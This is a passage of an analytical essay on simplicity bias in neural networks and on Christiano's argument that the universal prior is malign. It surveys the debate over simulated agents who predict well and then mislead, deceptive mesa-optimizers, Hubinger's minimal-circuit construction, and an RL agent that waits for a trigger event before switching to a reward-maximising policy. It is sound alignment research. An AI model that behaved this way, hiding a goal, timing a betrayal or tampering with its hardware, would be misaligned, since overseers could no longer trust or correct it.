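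Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) studies the same connection without the usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same source. For any reference setting of the weights, let V be the fraction of weight space that agrees with it to within ε on every input the network might receive. A Bayesian learner's total prediction error is then at most the reference's own error, plus ε for each example, plus log₂(1/V) bits. That last term works like a description length. To cover unfamiliar inputs, it requires agreement on every possible input, whereas the learning coefficient requires only a low average error on the training source, so a rule can be simple by one measure and complex by the other.

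Bushnaq then asks whether Bayesian learning on networks amounts to Solomonoff's method with limits on time and memory. It would if networks could also imitate programs efficiently, so that every short program got a large share of weight space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because a family of polynomials also counts as a "network" in the theorem, and random polynomials are unlikely to behave like random programs. Bushnaq also found the proof harder than expected for transformers that write out intermediate steps, even though these can in principle run any program.

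Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has a result in both directions, but it is about the size of the weights and not about their probability. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. Musat proves that the smallest total weight size with which a network can compute a function f approaches, in units of the smallest allowed weight,

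K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. To turn a network into a program, one lists its non-zero weights and where they are. To turn a program into a network, one stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, and adds a fixed circuit that reads and runs it. The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight carries about log₂ K(f) bits. A function with a million-bit program needs roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

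The theorem assumes a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, has memory that grows as it runs, and stores its weights at a fixed precision. It concerns the best possible weights and does not establish whether gradient descent finds them.

It also fails to give odds per bit. For a million-bit function, an extra bit adds only about a twentieth of a unit to the minimum weight size, and for longer functions it adds less. But the number of functions doubles with each bit, so, as Musat points out, a prior that falls exponentially with minimum weight size can't add up to 1, however fast it falls. Drawing weights independently at random for ever larger networks of this kind doesn't help either. Unless the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, almost all the networks produce no output. If it grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly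 rare. Whether the second case could still produce a sensible prior over programs is an open question.

### Short programs that are hard for networks

Most networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers, unlike the looped design that Musat assumes. A program can repeat a step a thousand times with an instruction of about ten bits, but a fixed-depth network needs separate machinery for each repetition, and it can't compute the function at all if that takes more steps than its layers can perform. For such networks Musat refers to a 2025 theorem by Arthur Jacot, which ties weight size to circuit size, the number of gates needed when nothing can be reused. Circuit size is closer to a count of the work done than to the length of the instructions. So a fixed-depth network favours short, slow programs much less than the universal prior does, much as a prior with a speed penalty would.

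Language models that write out their reasoning regain some ability to loop, because they read their own earlier text before producing more. Musat notes that this lets transformers run any program in principle. Each pass through the layers still has a fixed depth, and the same restriction applies to what the model learns to do within one pass.

A function with a short program can be harder for a neural network to learn than one with a much longer description. A parity function, which reports whether an odd number of k chosen input bits are 1, takes only a few lines of code. Yet *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof by Shoshani and Shamir that networks with one hidden layer fail to learn fixed parities, with guarantees of failure that strengthen exponentially in k. By contrast, a weighted sum of a thousand inputs, with an arbitrary 8-bit coefficient for each, takes about 8,000 bits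 to write down, but a single unit can compute it. The same paper cites work by Nakkiran and colleagues in which gradient descent learned something close to a linear rule of this type before anything more complicated.

These examples also show why gradient descent can't be treated as a random draw in every case. A random draw can land on any solution, however isolated, but gradient descent moves through weight space in small steps that usually lower the loss. It may therefore never reach a solution that lowers the loss only once most of its parts are in place. An early, simple rule that already explains most of the data can also shape what the network learns next.

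The strength and even the direction of the bias depend on the architecture. *Sometimes less is more* reports that Teney and colleagues used special response functions to design networks that favour complex functions over simple ones. It also describes work on transformers with a simplicity bias so extreme that they fail to learn the right rule from some specially constructed noisy data sets. Mingard and colleagues changed the bias just by enlarging the starting weights.

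*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that language models' success at compressing text does not show that they approximate the universal prior. Text has many statistical regularities, such as which words tend to follow which, and a model can compress it well by learning those without finding any underlying program. The paper proposes comparing sequences that look alike statistically but differ in the length of the programs that generate them. For instance, the digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, but a short program can generate them. A predictor that approximated the universal prior would eventually predict the digits of π better than random digits.

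### Whether larger networks have a stronger bias

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has argued that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity. If so, description-length arguments would gain force as AI systems grow. The claim draws support from double descent, a pattern in which performance on new data gets worse as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then improves as it grows further. A network at that size has few ways to fit the data, so training may not find a simple one. A larger network has many, and if training favours the simplest, it can find a simpler one.

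Double descent concerns errors on new data, though, and greater simplicity is only one possible explanation for it. The measurements by Mingard and colleagues give the claim little support. The researchers compared their small networks with a mathematical model of infinitely wide ones and found that the predictions closely matched. They conclude that size is not an important factor in why such networks generalise at all, but allow that width may affect how well they generalise.

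Depth also affects the bias towards simple functions. In the image experiments, adding layers to networks with large starting weights pushed them further into the chaotic regime and increased their errors on new images. In Fink's gate networks, extra layers strengthen the bias up to a point, beyond which the networks compute almost nothing but constant functions. A deeper network can also carry out more steps in sequence, so some functions that were hard or impossible for a shallow network become easy. Growing a network may therefore change which functions count as simple, and a goal that is simpler than another for a small network need not be simpler for a large one.

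### From truth tables to language models

The clearest evidence for odds of about two to one per bit comes from networks whose entire behaviour fits in 128 bits. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to write out the function it computes or estimate that function's probability by drawing random weights. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training procedure adds to the simplicity bias of random weights.

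Developers also train these models in stages, first to predict text and later with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The later stage starts from the weights that the text training produced, so P(f) for random weights is the wrong prior for it. The model's outputs also determine which situations it receives rewards in, so the examples aren't the independent draws from a fixed source that the free-energy formula requires. Bushnaq's bound doesn't require this, but it still applies to Bayesian learning, not to reinforcement learning by gradient descent.

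For a goal that emerges at this stage, the relevant quantity is closer to the conditional complexity K(x|y), where x is the goal and y is the pretrained model. Some evidence suggests that this can be very small. Urdshals and colleagues cite an experiment by Aghajanyan and colleagues on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, in which adjusting 200 numbers achieved 90 per cent of the performance of retraining the whole model on a new task. If a few hundred numbers can redirect a model that already has the relevant concepts, two goals whose descriptions from scratch differ in length by thousands of bits may require changes of nearly the same size to that model. Measurements of simplicity bias in randomly initialised networks cannot show which change would be smaller.

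## The argument that the universal prior is malign

The malign-prior argument, which Paul Christiano published in 2016, concerns an idealised predictor that uses the universal prior itself. Each extra bit of length therefore halves a program's weight by definition, and the argument does not depend on evidence about how neural networks learn. Christiano concluded that most of the weight among programs that fit the predictor's data may belong to programs containing intelligent beings who want to influence whoever relies on the forecasts.

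### Christiano's argument step by step

Christiano starts by supposing that we record a camera's output as a string of bits, use the universal prior to predict the next bits, and base important decisions on those predictions.

1. Some very short programs specify a whole universe with regular laws and run it for a very long time. Christiano expects that a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with only two to four internal states can do this.

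2. Life evolves in some of these universes. Some of it becomes intelligent agents with goals, who spread until they control most of their universe.

3. Each program also has a rule that turns events in its universe into output bits. It might report the state of one particular location at regular intervals.

4. The agents work out their physics and find that it has a very short description in some programming language. They realise that any universal prior based on that language gives weight to their universe, and so to whatever their universe's program outputs.

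5. They work out which output rules are simplest, and take control of the places that those rules read.

6. They look for people who use such a prior to make important decisions, work out what data those people will receive, and send the same data through the places they control. Their program's output then matches the camera's, so it keeps its weight while programs that predict wrongly drop out.

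7. Just before an important decision, they send bits that will lead the decision-maker to do what they want.

None of these steps has to be likely. If one civilisation in a thousand follows the plan, the effect is the same as making the program about 10 bits longer.

Christiano later explained that nobody has to run these programs. The universal prior is a mathematical object, and he imagines an AI that reasons about it abstractly and concludes that such agents account for much of its weight. He accepts that this raises a question in decision theory, because the agents need a reason to act on the chance that someone is reasoning about them. If no civilisation finds that reason convincing, the argument fails.

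### Why a detour can be the shortest route

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the idea with an invented programming language called python^10. Before running a program, python^10 replaces each run of ten identical letters or digits outside quotation marks with a single copy, and deletes all other letters and digits there. It then runs the result as ordinary Python, so the command "print" takes 50 letters. But Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. Writing "exec" takes 40 letters, and the quoted text needs no repetition. A 1,000-letter program therefore takes 10,000 letters if written directly in python^10, but only about 1,040 if written in ordinary Python and run with exec.

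The shortest version of nearly every program in python^10 therefore goes through ordinary Python. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass it. Xu suggests that a simpler universe could play the role of exec, because the shortest way to predict events in our universe might be to simulate another one whose inhabitants are predicting ours. Using exec adds a known 40 letters to a program, but critics of the argument dispute how much length simulating another universe would add.

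### The two programs in bits

Suppose we want to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Xu thinks simulating the universe may well take the fewest bits. Its laws and starting conditions may be simple, whereas a record of every electron on Earth would take around 10^51 bits. The program then also needs a pointer, which here means instructions for finding the right place in the simulated universe and turning what happens there into bits. For the camera, the honest program's length is

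physics and starting conditions of our universe + pointer to the camera

and the length of its rival is

physics and starting conditions of the agents' universe + an output channel they control + their decision to use it + their choice of our camera's data

The pointer to the camera may be long. The data might be magnetised spots on a hard drive, on a planet moving through space, and the pointer has to pick out those spots from everything else in the universe. The agents' program doesn't need this pointer because the agents find the camera themselves, but it does need bits to specify that they choose our camera over everyone else's.

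Christiano compares total weights, which makes the pointer cancel. Let H be the combined weight of the honest programs for all the data streams the agents would like to imitate, and let A be the combined weight of the programs whose agents imitate those streams. If the agents choose among the streams in proportion to the honest programs' weights, their programs outweigh the honest ones on every stream whenever A is greater than H.

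For example, suppose the honest program for our camera takes 1,000 bits and H is 2^−100. Our camera's share of H is then 2^−900, so the agents choose it with that probability. If A is 2^−80, the agents' programs that output our camera's data have a combined weight of 2^−980. They outweigh the honest program by 20 bits, or about a million to one. The margin would not change if the honest program took 2,000 bits and H stayed the same.

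This arithmetic is exact, and another step in Christiano's argument rests on a theorem about a forecaster's loss in bits. Averaged over the streams the agents target, no forecaster can have a lower loss than one who gives each stream its true probability. If the agents match those probabilities, their weight relative to their rivals should on average grow or hold steady as data come in, until they start to mislead. But no theorem establishes how much weight they start with. Christiano guesses that it could be more than a millionth or a billionth of the total.

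### Xu's estimates

Xu estimates the length of the agents' program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules and can produce very complicated patterns.

| Quantity | Xu's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language | Programs that people have written |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes, for an 8-by-8 block of cells | Guess |
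| Rule for reading output from a cell | 2 bytes | Guess |
| Whole universe with agents | About 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 | Sum of the figures above, with a guessed range |
| Data that identify one important decision | At least a megabyte | Guess |
| Universes with a prior that favours the agents | One in a million to one in a billion | Guess |
| Decisions that are important | One in a thousand | Guess |

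The 8-byte figure for the starting pattern is an extrapolation. Xu notes that ten cells are enough to start a pattern that grows forever, and that a twelve-cell pattern can copy itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Neither example shows that a block of 64 cells can produce anything that does physics.

The comparison between 16 bytes and a megabyte is also misleading. Xu reasons that any program that fits a megabyte of observations must be at least a million bytes long, which is more than enough to specify a universe with agents. But a short program can produce a long string. If our universe has simple laws and a simple beginning, the honest program might be far shorter than the data it generates. If the data contain true randomness, the honest and malign programs both need bits to reproduce it. So we can't tell from the length of the data which program is shorter, and Xu concedes that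 this part of the estimate has "some cart-horse issues".

The table's last two rows give what Christiano and Xu call the anthropic update. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists. Here, the agents reason that they can only influence predictors whose prior gives their universe a large weight, so they ignore all the others. If only one universe in a million uses such a prior, the agents can put a million times as much weight on each remaining predictor, a gain of about 20 bits. If it is one in a billion, the gain is about 30 bits. Ignoring unimportant decisions adds another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40. The proportions are guesses, although the conversion from proportions to bits is exact. The comparison between A and H already includes this gain, because H counts only the streams the agents want to imitate.

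The choice of language matters much more than this update. The longest and shortest programs for the Game of Life differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits. Xu uses the 6-byte figure because the agents will concentrate on predictors whose language makes their universe simple. That is reasonable for a predictor that uses that language, but for any other predictor, Xu needs some other universe with agents to be simple in that predictor's language. This may well be true, but the Game of Life figures don't establish it.

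### Can the agents find their output channel?

Michael Cohen objects that the agents can't know how to send their message. On the machine he describes, their universe exists in the working memory, and the machine writes its output on a separate tape that it never reads, so nothing the agents observe can reveal what is on that tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0. Cohen gives the example of a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, so it takes about 127 bits to pick one, and intelligence doesn't help the agents guess which one is theirs.

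Cohen also argues that the agents have little reason to interfere. If they think someone is simulating them because their universe's output has matched some real data so far, the best way to preserve the match is to carry on as before.

Christiano replies that the agents don't have to know their output rule. They can guess, and the programs in which they guess correctly still have weight. This weight may be tiny, but so is the honest program's. Reading the data from a particular camera takes many extra instructions, and none of the 3^80 simple rules would do it. A civilisation that wants a simple rule to pick up its message can make the message much easier to read than a camera's hard drive. It could build vast numbers of copies, arrange star-sized clumps of matter, encode the message in the highest-energy events in its universe, or do all three at once.

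Christiano also explains why the symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't protect us. Suppose the data so far are 0110 and the agents want us to predict a 1, so they send 01101. If their machine swaps the two digits, it outputs 10010, which doesn't match our data, so we discard that program instead of using it to predict a 0. The symmetry therefore adds one bit to the length of both the agents' program and the honest one.

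Another difficulty is that the agents evolve late, when a simple output rule may already have produced a lot of output. Xu answers that the honest program also has to wait, since the camera doesn't exist when the universe begins. The agents may even have an advantage, because they can wait for a time step that is easy to specify, while the camera starts recording whenever somebody switches it on. An arbitrary step among the first 10^100 takes about 332 bits to specify, but "step 10^100" takes very few.

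I think these replies adequately answer the claim that the agents can't influence the output at all, but they don't establish how many bits that influence takes.

 Cohen eventually estimated each requirement separately.

| Requirement | Cohen's estimate | Cohen's range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10 to 50 |
| The machine has not yet started its output | 18 bits | 10 to 30 |
| The agents guess a channel that works | 40 bits | 18 to 150 |
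| They decide to imitate important data streams | 15 bits | 8 to 35 |
| They later decide to mislead | 5 bits | 1 to 12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 bits | |
| A program that selects important data streams directly | 30 bits | 18 to 100 |

The last row describes a rival that makes the anthropic update but contains no agents, so nothing inside it can turn against us later. It searches possible universes for data that matter to decision-makers and outputs what it finds. In the notation of the earlier comparison, A would be about 2^−96 and H at least 2^−30, so the odds against the agents would be at least 2^66 to 1.

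Christiano disagrees with several of these numbers. The 20 bits for the agents' two decisions imply that only about one civilisation in a million tries to mislead anyone, which he finds surprisingly low, though "not totally indefensible". He also proposes a different program for the agents' side, which searches universes for whatever conspicuous signal a civilisation can most easily produce. He expects this program to be shorter than one that searches for important predictions. Cohen reduced his estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25 during the exchange, but still thought the two programs would be similar in length.

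Neither wrote out any of these programs, so all the figures are guesses. Even if Cohen's figures were right for one language, a lead of 66 bits is small enough that another reasonable language could reverse it.

### Does turning malign take extra bits?

A simpler objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then misleads must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. This is true if a programmer adds the switch by hand. If the instruction "after step N, output the opposite" takes 30 bits, the altered program has about a billionth of the original's weight.

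Xu replies that the agents' program contains no such instruction. The agents predict well and then mislead because this serves their goals, which arise from the evolution that the program already simulates. Extra bits are needed only because some agents would behave differently, and Cohen put the number at 5. So the objection rules out an honest program with a betrayal added to it, but not a program whose inhabitants decide to betray us.

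Solomonoff's theorem bounds total error, so it limits how often the agents can mislead, but not when. A program that outputs a wrong bit drops out, so if all the agents' programs mislead at the same moment and the real data contradict them, the honest program takes over. A few errors could still come at the worst possible moments, and one may be enough if it affects a decision that nobody can reverse. In Xu's example, people use the prior to decide what program to write and run next, and the agents could exploit this to get their own program running in our universe.

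### Can the agents reason about a prior that contains them?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different problem. No program can compute the universal prior, and the agents live inside a program, so they can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use an approximation, and it is unclear whether they could influence those people's forecasts.

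Suppose the agents simulate a universe in which someone approximates the prior by running many programs, including the one that produces the agents' universe. The simulation then contains a copy of the agents' universe, which contains another simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because the machine also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies and run all the other programs. By the time the agents see which of their actions the predictor reads, they may have taken that action long ago.

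Speed causes a second difficulty. People who need forecasts in a reasonable time will choose a method that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates billions of years of evolution before it outputs anything is extremely slow. Nostalgebraist concludes that the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and have no influence over the practical methods they can reason about.

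Defenders answer that the agents don't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without simulating the government and the other nine experts. A chess program can choose good moves with a very crude model of how its opponent reasons about it. The agents might likewise reason about which universes are common and what their inhabitants tend to predict.

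Nostalgebraist accepts that such shortcuts exist, but doubts that we can safely ignore the errors they introduce. In some physical problems, a small effect changes the overall behaviour however small it gets. Air has very little viscosity, for example, but a theory that ignores viscosity omits the thin layer of slow air around a wing and gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Agents who approximate a predictor that approximates them might face a similar problem, since errors could build up from one level to the next.

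Christiano has worked on reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets programs make queries about one another without contradiction by allowing random answers. This doesn't clearly let the agents get a chosen message through. If they would do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the only consistent answer is a coin flip, which carries no message. If they would do whatever it predicts, many answers are consistent, and the definition doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. To settle the matter, someone would need to build a formal model in which the agents do get a chosen message through.

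### Would the agents bother?

The weight A also depends on what the agents want. Xu considers the objection that simulating other universes takes a lot of computing power, which the agents could use for things they value directly. Running time does not affect a program's weight in the universal prior, but it does limit what the agents can compute. Xu answers that a civilisation does most of this computation once and can then target many universes, and that some universes will have far more computing power than others.

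The agents in different universes may also want opposite things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that a hundred equally influential civilisations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, which gives each of them a hundredth of the gains on average. Acting this rarely need not reduce their combined influence much. If their programs together outweigh the honest one by 1,000 to 1, they hold 99.9 per cent of the weight. If only 1 per cent of the civilisations act, their programs still outweigh the honest one by 10 to 1 and hold about 91 per cent.

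A civilisation that could manipulate others might itself become a victim. Nostalgebraist suggests that civilisations which reason alike would see that they are all better off if nobody manipulates anyone, and so would refrain. Xu describes a related outcome in which everyone distrusts the universal prior, so nobody uses it and there is nothing to manipulate. Xu adds that this breaks down if the inhabitants of some universes haven't noticed the danger. All of this is speculation about the motives of unknown beings, and no theorem about description length constrains it.

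### The same argument without the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024) claims in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument depends mainly on reasoning about simulations. In his story, humans in a dispute with an alien civilisation consult an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. They ask whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and if they give in.

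By ordinary reasoning, the Oracle would expect the humans to win and the president to be pleased. But it also reasons that civilisations elsewhere can easily run millions of simulations of an Oracle facing this decision, so it is probably in one. It infers that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to the humans', so they would show it an approving president if it advised giving in and a disapproving one if it advised war. The Oracle predicts accordingly, and the humans surrender territory they could have kept.

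This story doesn't require a universal prior. Matolcsi says the prior only supplies a way to weight observers in an infinite universe, where counting them doesn't work. In the Oracle's story the simulators win by running many simulations, but in Christiano's version they might run only one, as long as its location has a short description.

Matolcsi argues that the main mistake is in the question the humans ask. They want to know which choice is best, and the choice matters far more if they are in the real universe than in a small simulation. A method that weighted each possibility by its importance would therefore give little weight to small simulations. The Oracle's probabilities ignore importance, so anyone who can run enough simulations can change them.

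If Matolcsi is right, replacing the universal prior won't remove the problem as long as the new prior also leads the predictor to conclude that it is probably in a simulation. But his version drops the conversion of bits into weight, the only part of Christiano's argument that has an exact rule. Cole Wyeth commented on Matolcsi's essay that this loses very little, because nobody had done a rigorous calculation for the original argument either. At the time, Wyeth rejected both versions.

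### Wei Dai's accounting and Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth partly reversed this view in April 2025, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. The essay calls the universe that contains the predictor Predictoria, and the universe that contains the manipulators Adversaria. It quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, who assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics, P, but different starting conditions. The shortest program for the real predictor's observations then has a length of about

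K(P) + K(Predictoria's start | P) + length of the pointer to the predictor

while the shortest program for a simulated predictor's observations takes about

K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + length of the pointer to the simulation

The description lengths of the laws cancel in the comparison. Adversaria's civilisation and its computers add nothing to the description length, because they develop from Adversaria's starting conditions. If the remaining terms are similar, each simulation has about as much weight as the real predictor. Wei Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, and concludes that together they far outweigh the real predictor.

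This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the pointers. As Wyeth points out in the discussion of the essay, running a trillion simulations doesn't multiply the weight by a trillion. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the pointers into one universe add up to at most 1, however many simulations it contains. Singling out one of a trillion equally accessible copies takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion. Extra copies help only if they make it easier for a short pointer to land on one.

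Wyeth adds that the program also has to specify when Adversaria intervenes. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer as time passes, and if no intervention occurs, the probability the predictor gives to one should eventually become negligible. This decline is very slow, because twenty bits are enough to pick out any of the first million moments and thirty are enough for any of the first billion. Wei Dai argues that the simulations needn't lose weight, because Adversaria can stop each one after intervening and use its computing power to start another from the predictor's current state.

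Wyeth used to think that the universal prior simply tracks the evidence, so if it gave a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should too, and it would be wrong to call this an attack. Wyeth abandoned this view because Solomonoff's method treats the observer as something outside the world. We know that our predictions are made by a physical object inside our universe, probably a brain or a computer. The universal prior doesn't assume this, and its data might as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. Adversaria's program can leave out most of these bits because its inhabitants only care about influencing decision-makers.

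The comparison then depends on whether these savings exceed the bits needed for Adversaria's physics, and Wyeth finds the answer unclear. Adversaria has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care a lot about other universes, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators whom they can't fully predict. Predictoria has to be computable, preferably simple, and able to work out what Adversaria wants. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

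## Whether the problem carries over to bounded predictors

Nobody can run the universal prior, so its malignity would matter in practice only if predictors that people can run could have a similar problem. The simplest way to get such a predictor is to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers.

### A prior with cut-offs

A bounded predictor can treat every string of N bits as a program, give all the strings equal weight, run each for at most T steps per prediction, and discard those that haven't produced a prediction by then. The resulting prior covers all programs up to length N and, as with the universal prior, gives a program of L bits a weight of at least 2^−L. With N = 100 and T equal to a trillion, one prediction takes about 10^42 steps, which is finite but far too many to run in practice.

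The rule for weighted mixtures implies that this predictor's total loss is at most L bits more than that of any L-bit program that runs within the time limit. If a 1,000-bit program predicts every bit correctly, the predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. Changing the reference machine adds at most the length of a translator to L, provided the translated program still fits within N and T.

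### A rival ten bits shorter than the truth

Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long and a rival is 990. The rival makes the same predictions until one chosen step, where it predicts the wrong bit. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the data have already eliminated every other program.

The rival has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the truth. The two agree up to the chosen step, so this ratio stays the same until then. At that step the predictor gives the true bit a probability of 1/1,025, so it loses log₂ 1,025, or just over 10 bits. The rival then drops out, and the predictor makes no more errors.

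The bound allows a total loss of 1,000 bits, so it permits up to a hundred errors of this kind, each adding 10 bits. Such an error adds the same loss whether it comes at step 100 or step one billion, and whether the prediction concerns the weather or the safety of an irreversible experiment.

The bound doesn't show that such a rival exists. Like the malign programs in Christiano's argument, the rival would need its own reason to predict well, such as a goal that good predictions would serve for a while.

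Commenters on Wyeth's essay about the malign prior disagreed over whether the bound excludes programs with goals. A defender of cut-off priors thought the error bound was enough. A sceptic replied that a goal-directed program can predict well enough on average to stay far below the bound, and can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction that serves its goal. It could also give false answers about actions that nobody is likely to take, since no data would contradict them. The defender answered that the bound covers the total expected loss over all the data, but the ten-bit example satisfies that bound too. The defender conceded that real programs might do more than output predictions, and could try to tamper with the hardware they run on.

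### What a time limit removes

A time limit excludes the simulated civilisations of Christiano's argument. If the limit T is 10^15 steps, no program can update each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe even once. The limit also excludes the benign program that simulates our own physics. The remaining candidates use approximations, and some may be general-purpose reasoners that work out the regularities in the data as they go. Such a reasoner can be short, and it doesn't need to simulate the evolution that produced it.

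The commenters also disagreed about whether such a reasoner would outweigh a direct description of the data. The defender of cut-offs thought that a learning program which finds a rule and runs it would almost never be the shortest way to implement that rule. The sceptic answered that the description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than many learning programs.

A learning program's weight halves for each bit of its length and each bit of loss it incurs while learning. Suppose the direct description takes 10,000 bits and the learner takes 500. If the learner's prior is no better suited to the data, it will lose about 10,000 bits before it has learned the rule. Its total is then 10,500 bits, so the direct description has more weight. If the learner's prior suits the data better and it loses only 9,000 bits, its total is 9,500 and it outweighs the direct description by 2^500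 to 1.

So a short reasoner wins only if it starts with better assumptions than the prior that contains it. Christiano expects it to, because an agent that thinks carefully before seeing any data can improve on "draw a random program", for example by making the anthropic update. The argument leaves open what else the agent would want, and nobody has measured how many bits the better assumptions would save.

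### Search as a compressed policy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a related reason to expect goal-directed programs. The paper is about mesa-optimizers, which are learned programs that search through possible actions for ones that score well on some objective. Such a program can be much shorter than a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that lists what to do in every situation.

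In the paper's example, a training process favours short programs and uses only one maze. Suppose the route has 10,000 junctions with two choices at each. Listing the turns takes about 10,000 bits, while a program that can search any maze might take 1,000. The training process could produce a general maze solver even though one fixed route would have been enough.

Whether a speed penalty reverses this depends on how it counts time. If reading out the turns takes 10,000 steps and searching takes a million, Levin's penalties are about 13 and 20 bits, so search is still strongly favored. If we measure circuit size instead, the list might need 10,000 gates and the search a million, because a Boolean circuit can't reuse its gates. The list is then favored unless there are many mazes to solve. For a thousand mazes, the lists need about ten million gates, while a single search circuit still needs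 a million.

In a discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose called the compression argument confused and asked for a rigorous definition of "search". Belrose also asked why search would count as compressed under the inductive bias of neural networks, and thought the networks were biased either against search or only towards harmless kinds of it. A maze solver searches but has no goals outside the maze. A system might also seek power without any identifiable search procedure inside it.

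The commenter defending the argument defined general-purpose search behaviourally, as the ability to take in any problem from a broad class and solve it. Such a system would probably break problems into smaller ones and use the same procedure on each. But the commenter conceded that nobody understands search or network biases well enough to make a formal argument, and doubted that internal search is a compressed solution in current architectures.

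Belrose's objection seems strong for networks of fixed depth, where each step of computation uses some of the network's limited capacity, much as each step in a circuit requires gates. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also acknowledges that gradient descent may be unable to find a search algorithm, even when search is the shorter solution.

### Minimal circuits

Short programs may contain unwanted optimisers, but perhaps fast ones don't. Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can contain an optimiser that solves it only as a means to some other end. He suspected that it can't, because such an optimiser has to work out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well. A proof would need a precise definition of an unwanted optimiser, which he didn't have. It would also have to cover circuits so scrambled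 that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that penalising computation doesn't guarantee safety. His construction has four steps.

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that reaches a required average score works by learning. On each task, it searches for a good model and then runs it. A typical task is "classify this image according to this training data".

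2. Suppose that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive model, meaning one that does well in training but fails harmfully elsewhere.

3. Combine the tasks into one. The combined task begins by choosing an original task at random, then follows that task's rules and rewards without ever crossing into another.

4. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the original set. The same circuit is therefore the smallest one that reaches the required score, and it still runs the deceptive model when the bad task comes up.

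The last two steps are sound, but the conclusion depends on the first two. A commenter pointed out that the proof would work for any property, not just deception. It shows that if a problem occurs with a set of tasks, it also occurs with a single task, but it doesn't show that the problem occurs in either case.

Another commenter doubted the first step, arguing that if the smallest circuit leaves out needless reasoning about deception, it should also leave out the search for a model and contain only the search's result. Hubinger replied that storing the results would make the circuit too large when there are enough tasks, as in the example of the thousand mazes. He expected that something like gradient descent would need a smaller circuit than a giant table of answers to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped (convex) function.

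That reply makes the first step plausible for very varied tasks. The second step depends on how the inner search chooses its models. Selecting the smallest outer circuit limits the computation used to find a model and run it, but it doesn't make the search select for small or fast models. If the search that needs the least computation favours short programs, the earlier worries about short programs apply to the models it chooses. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation can't be a complete solution, but leaves open whether it could be part of one.

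### An agent that stays close to an imitator

In the examples so far, a dangerous program had to outweigh the honest one to cause trouble. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a result in which a dangerous program can cause trouble even if it is far less probable than the honest one. The lead author is Michael Cohen, whose objections to the malign-prior argument appeared earlier.

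When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they often penalise the resulting agent for moving too far from the imitator, the pretrained model that it started as. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the agent to its probability under the imitator, averaged over the actions the agent takes. If the imitator gives a course of action a probability of 2^−20, an agent that always follows it has a KL divergence of 20 bits from the imitator.

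This penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, but not necessarily to the humans. Suppose the humans never press a certain button, while the imitator and the agent each press it once in a thousand opportunities. The imitator models the humans very well, and the agent matches the imitator perfectly. But the divergence of the agent from the humans is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses a button that they never press.

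Cohen and colleagues consider an imitator that uses the universal prior. For each program that models the humans, there is another that behaves identically until some event E happens and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The switch adds about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d

bits. Here U is the reward function, c is a number that the search for a high-reward policy needs as input, and d is a constant for the code that runs the search. If E has never happened, the original and altered programs have made the same predictions, so no amount of data has changed the odds between them. At least 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight therefore goes to the altered programs. An agent can wait for E and then follow the high-reward policy at a total cost of at most Δ bits.

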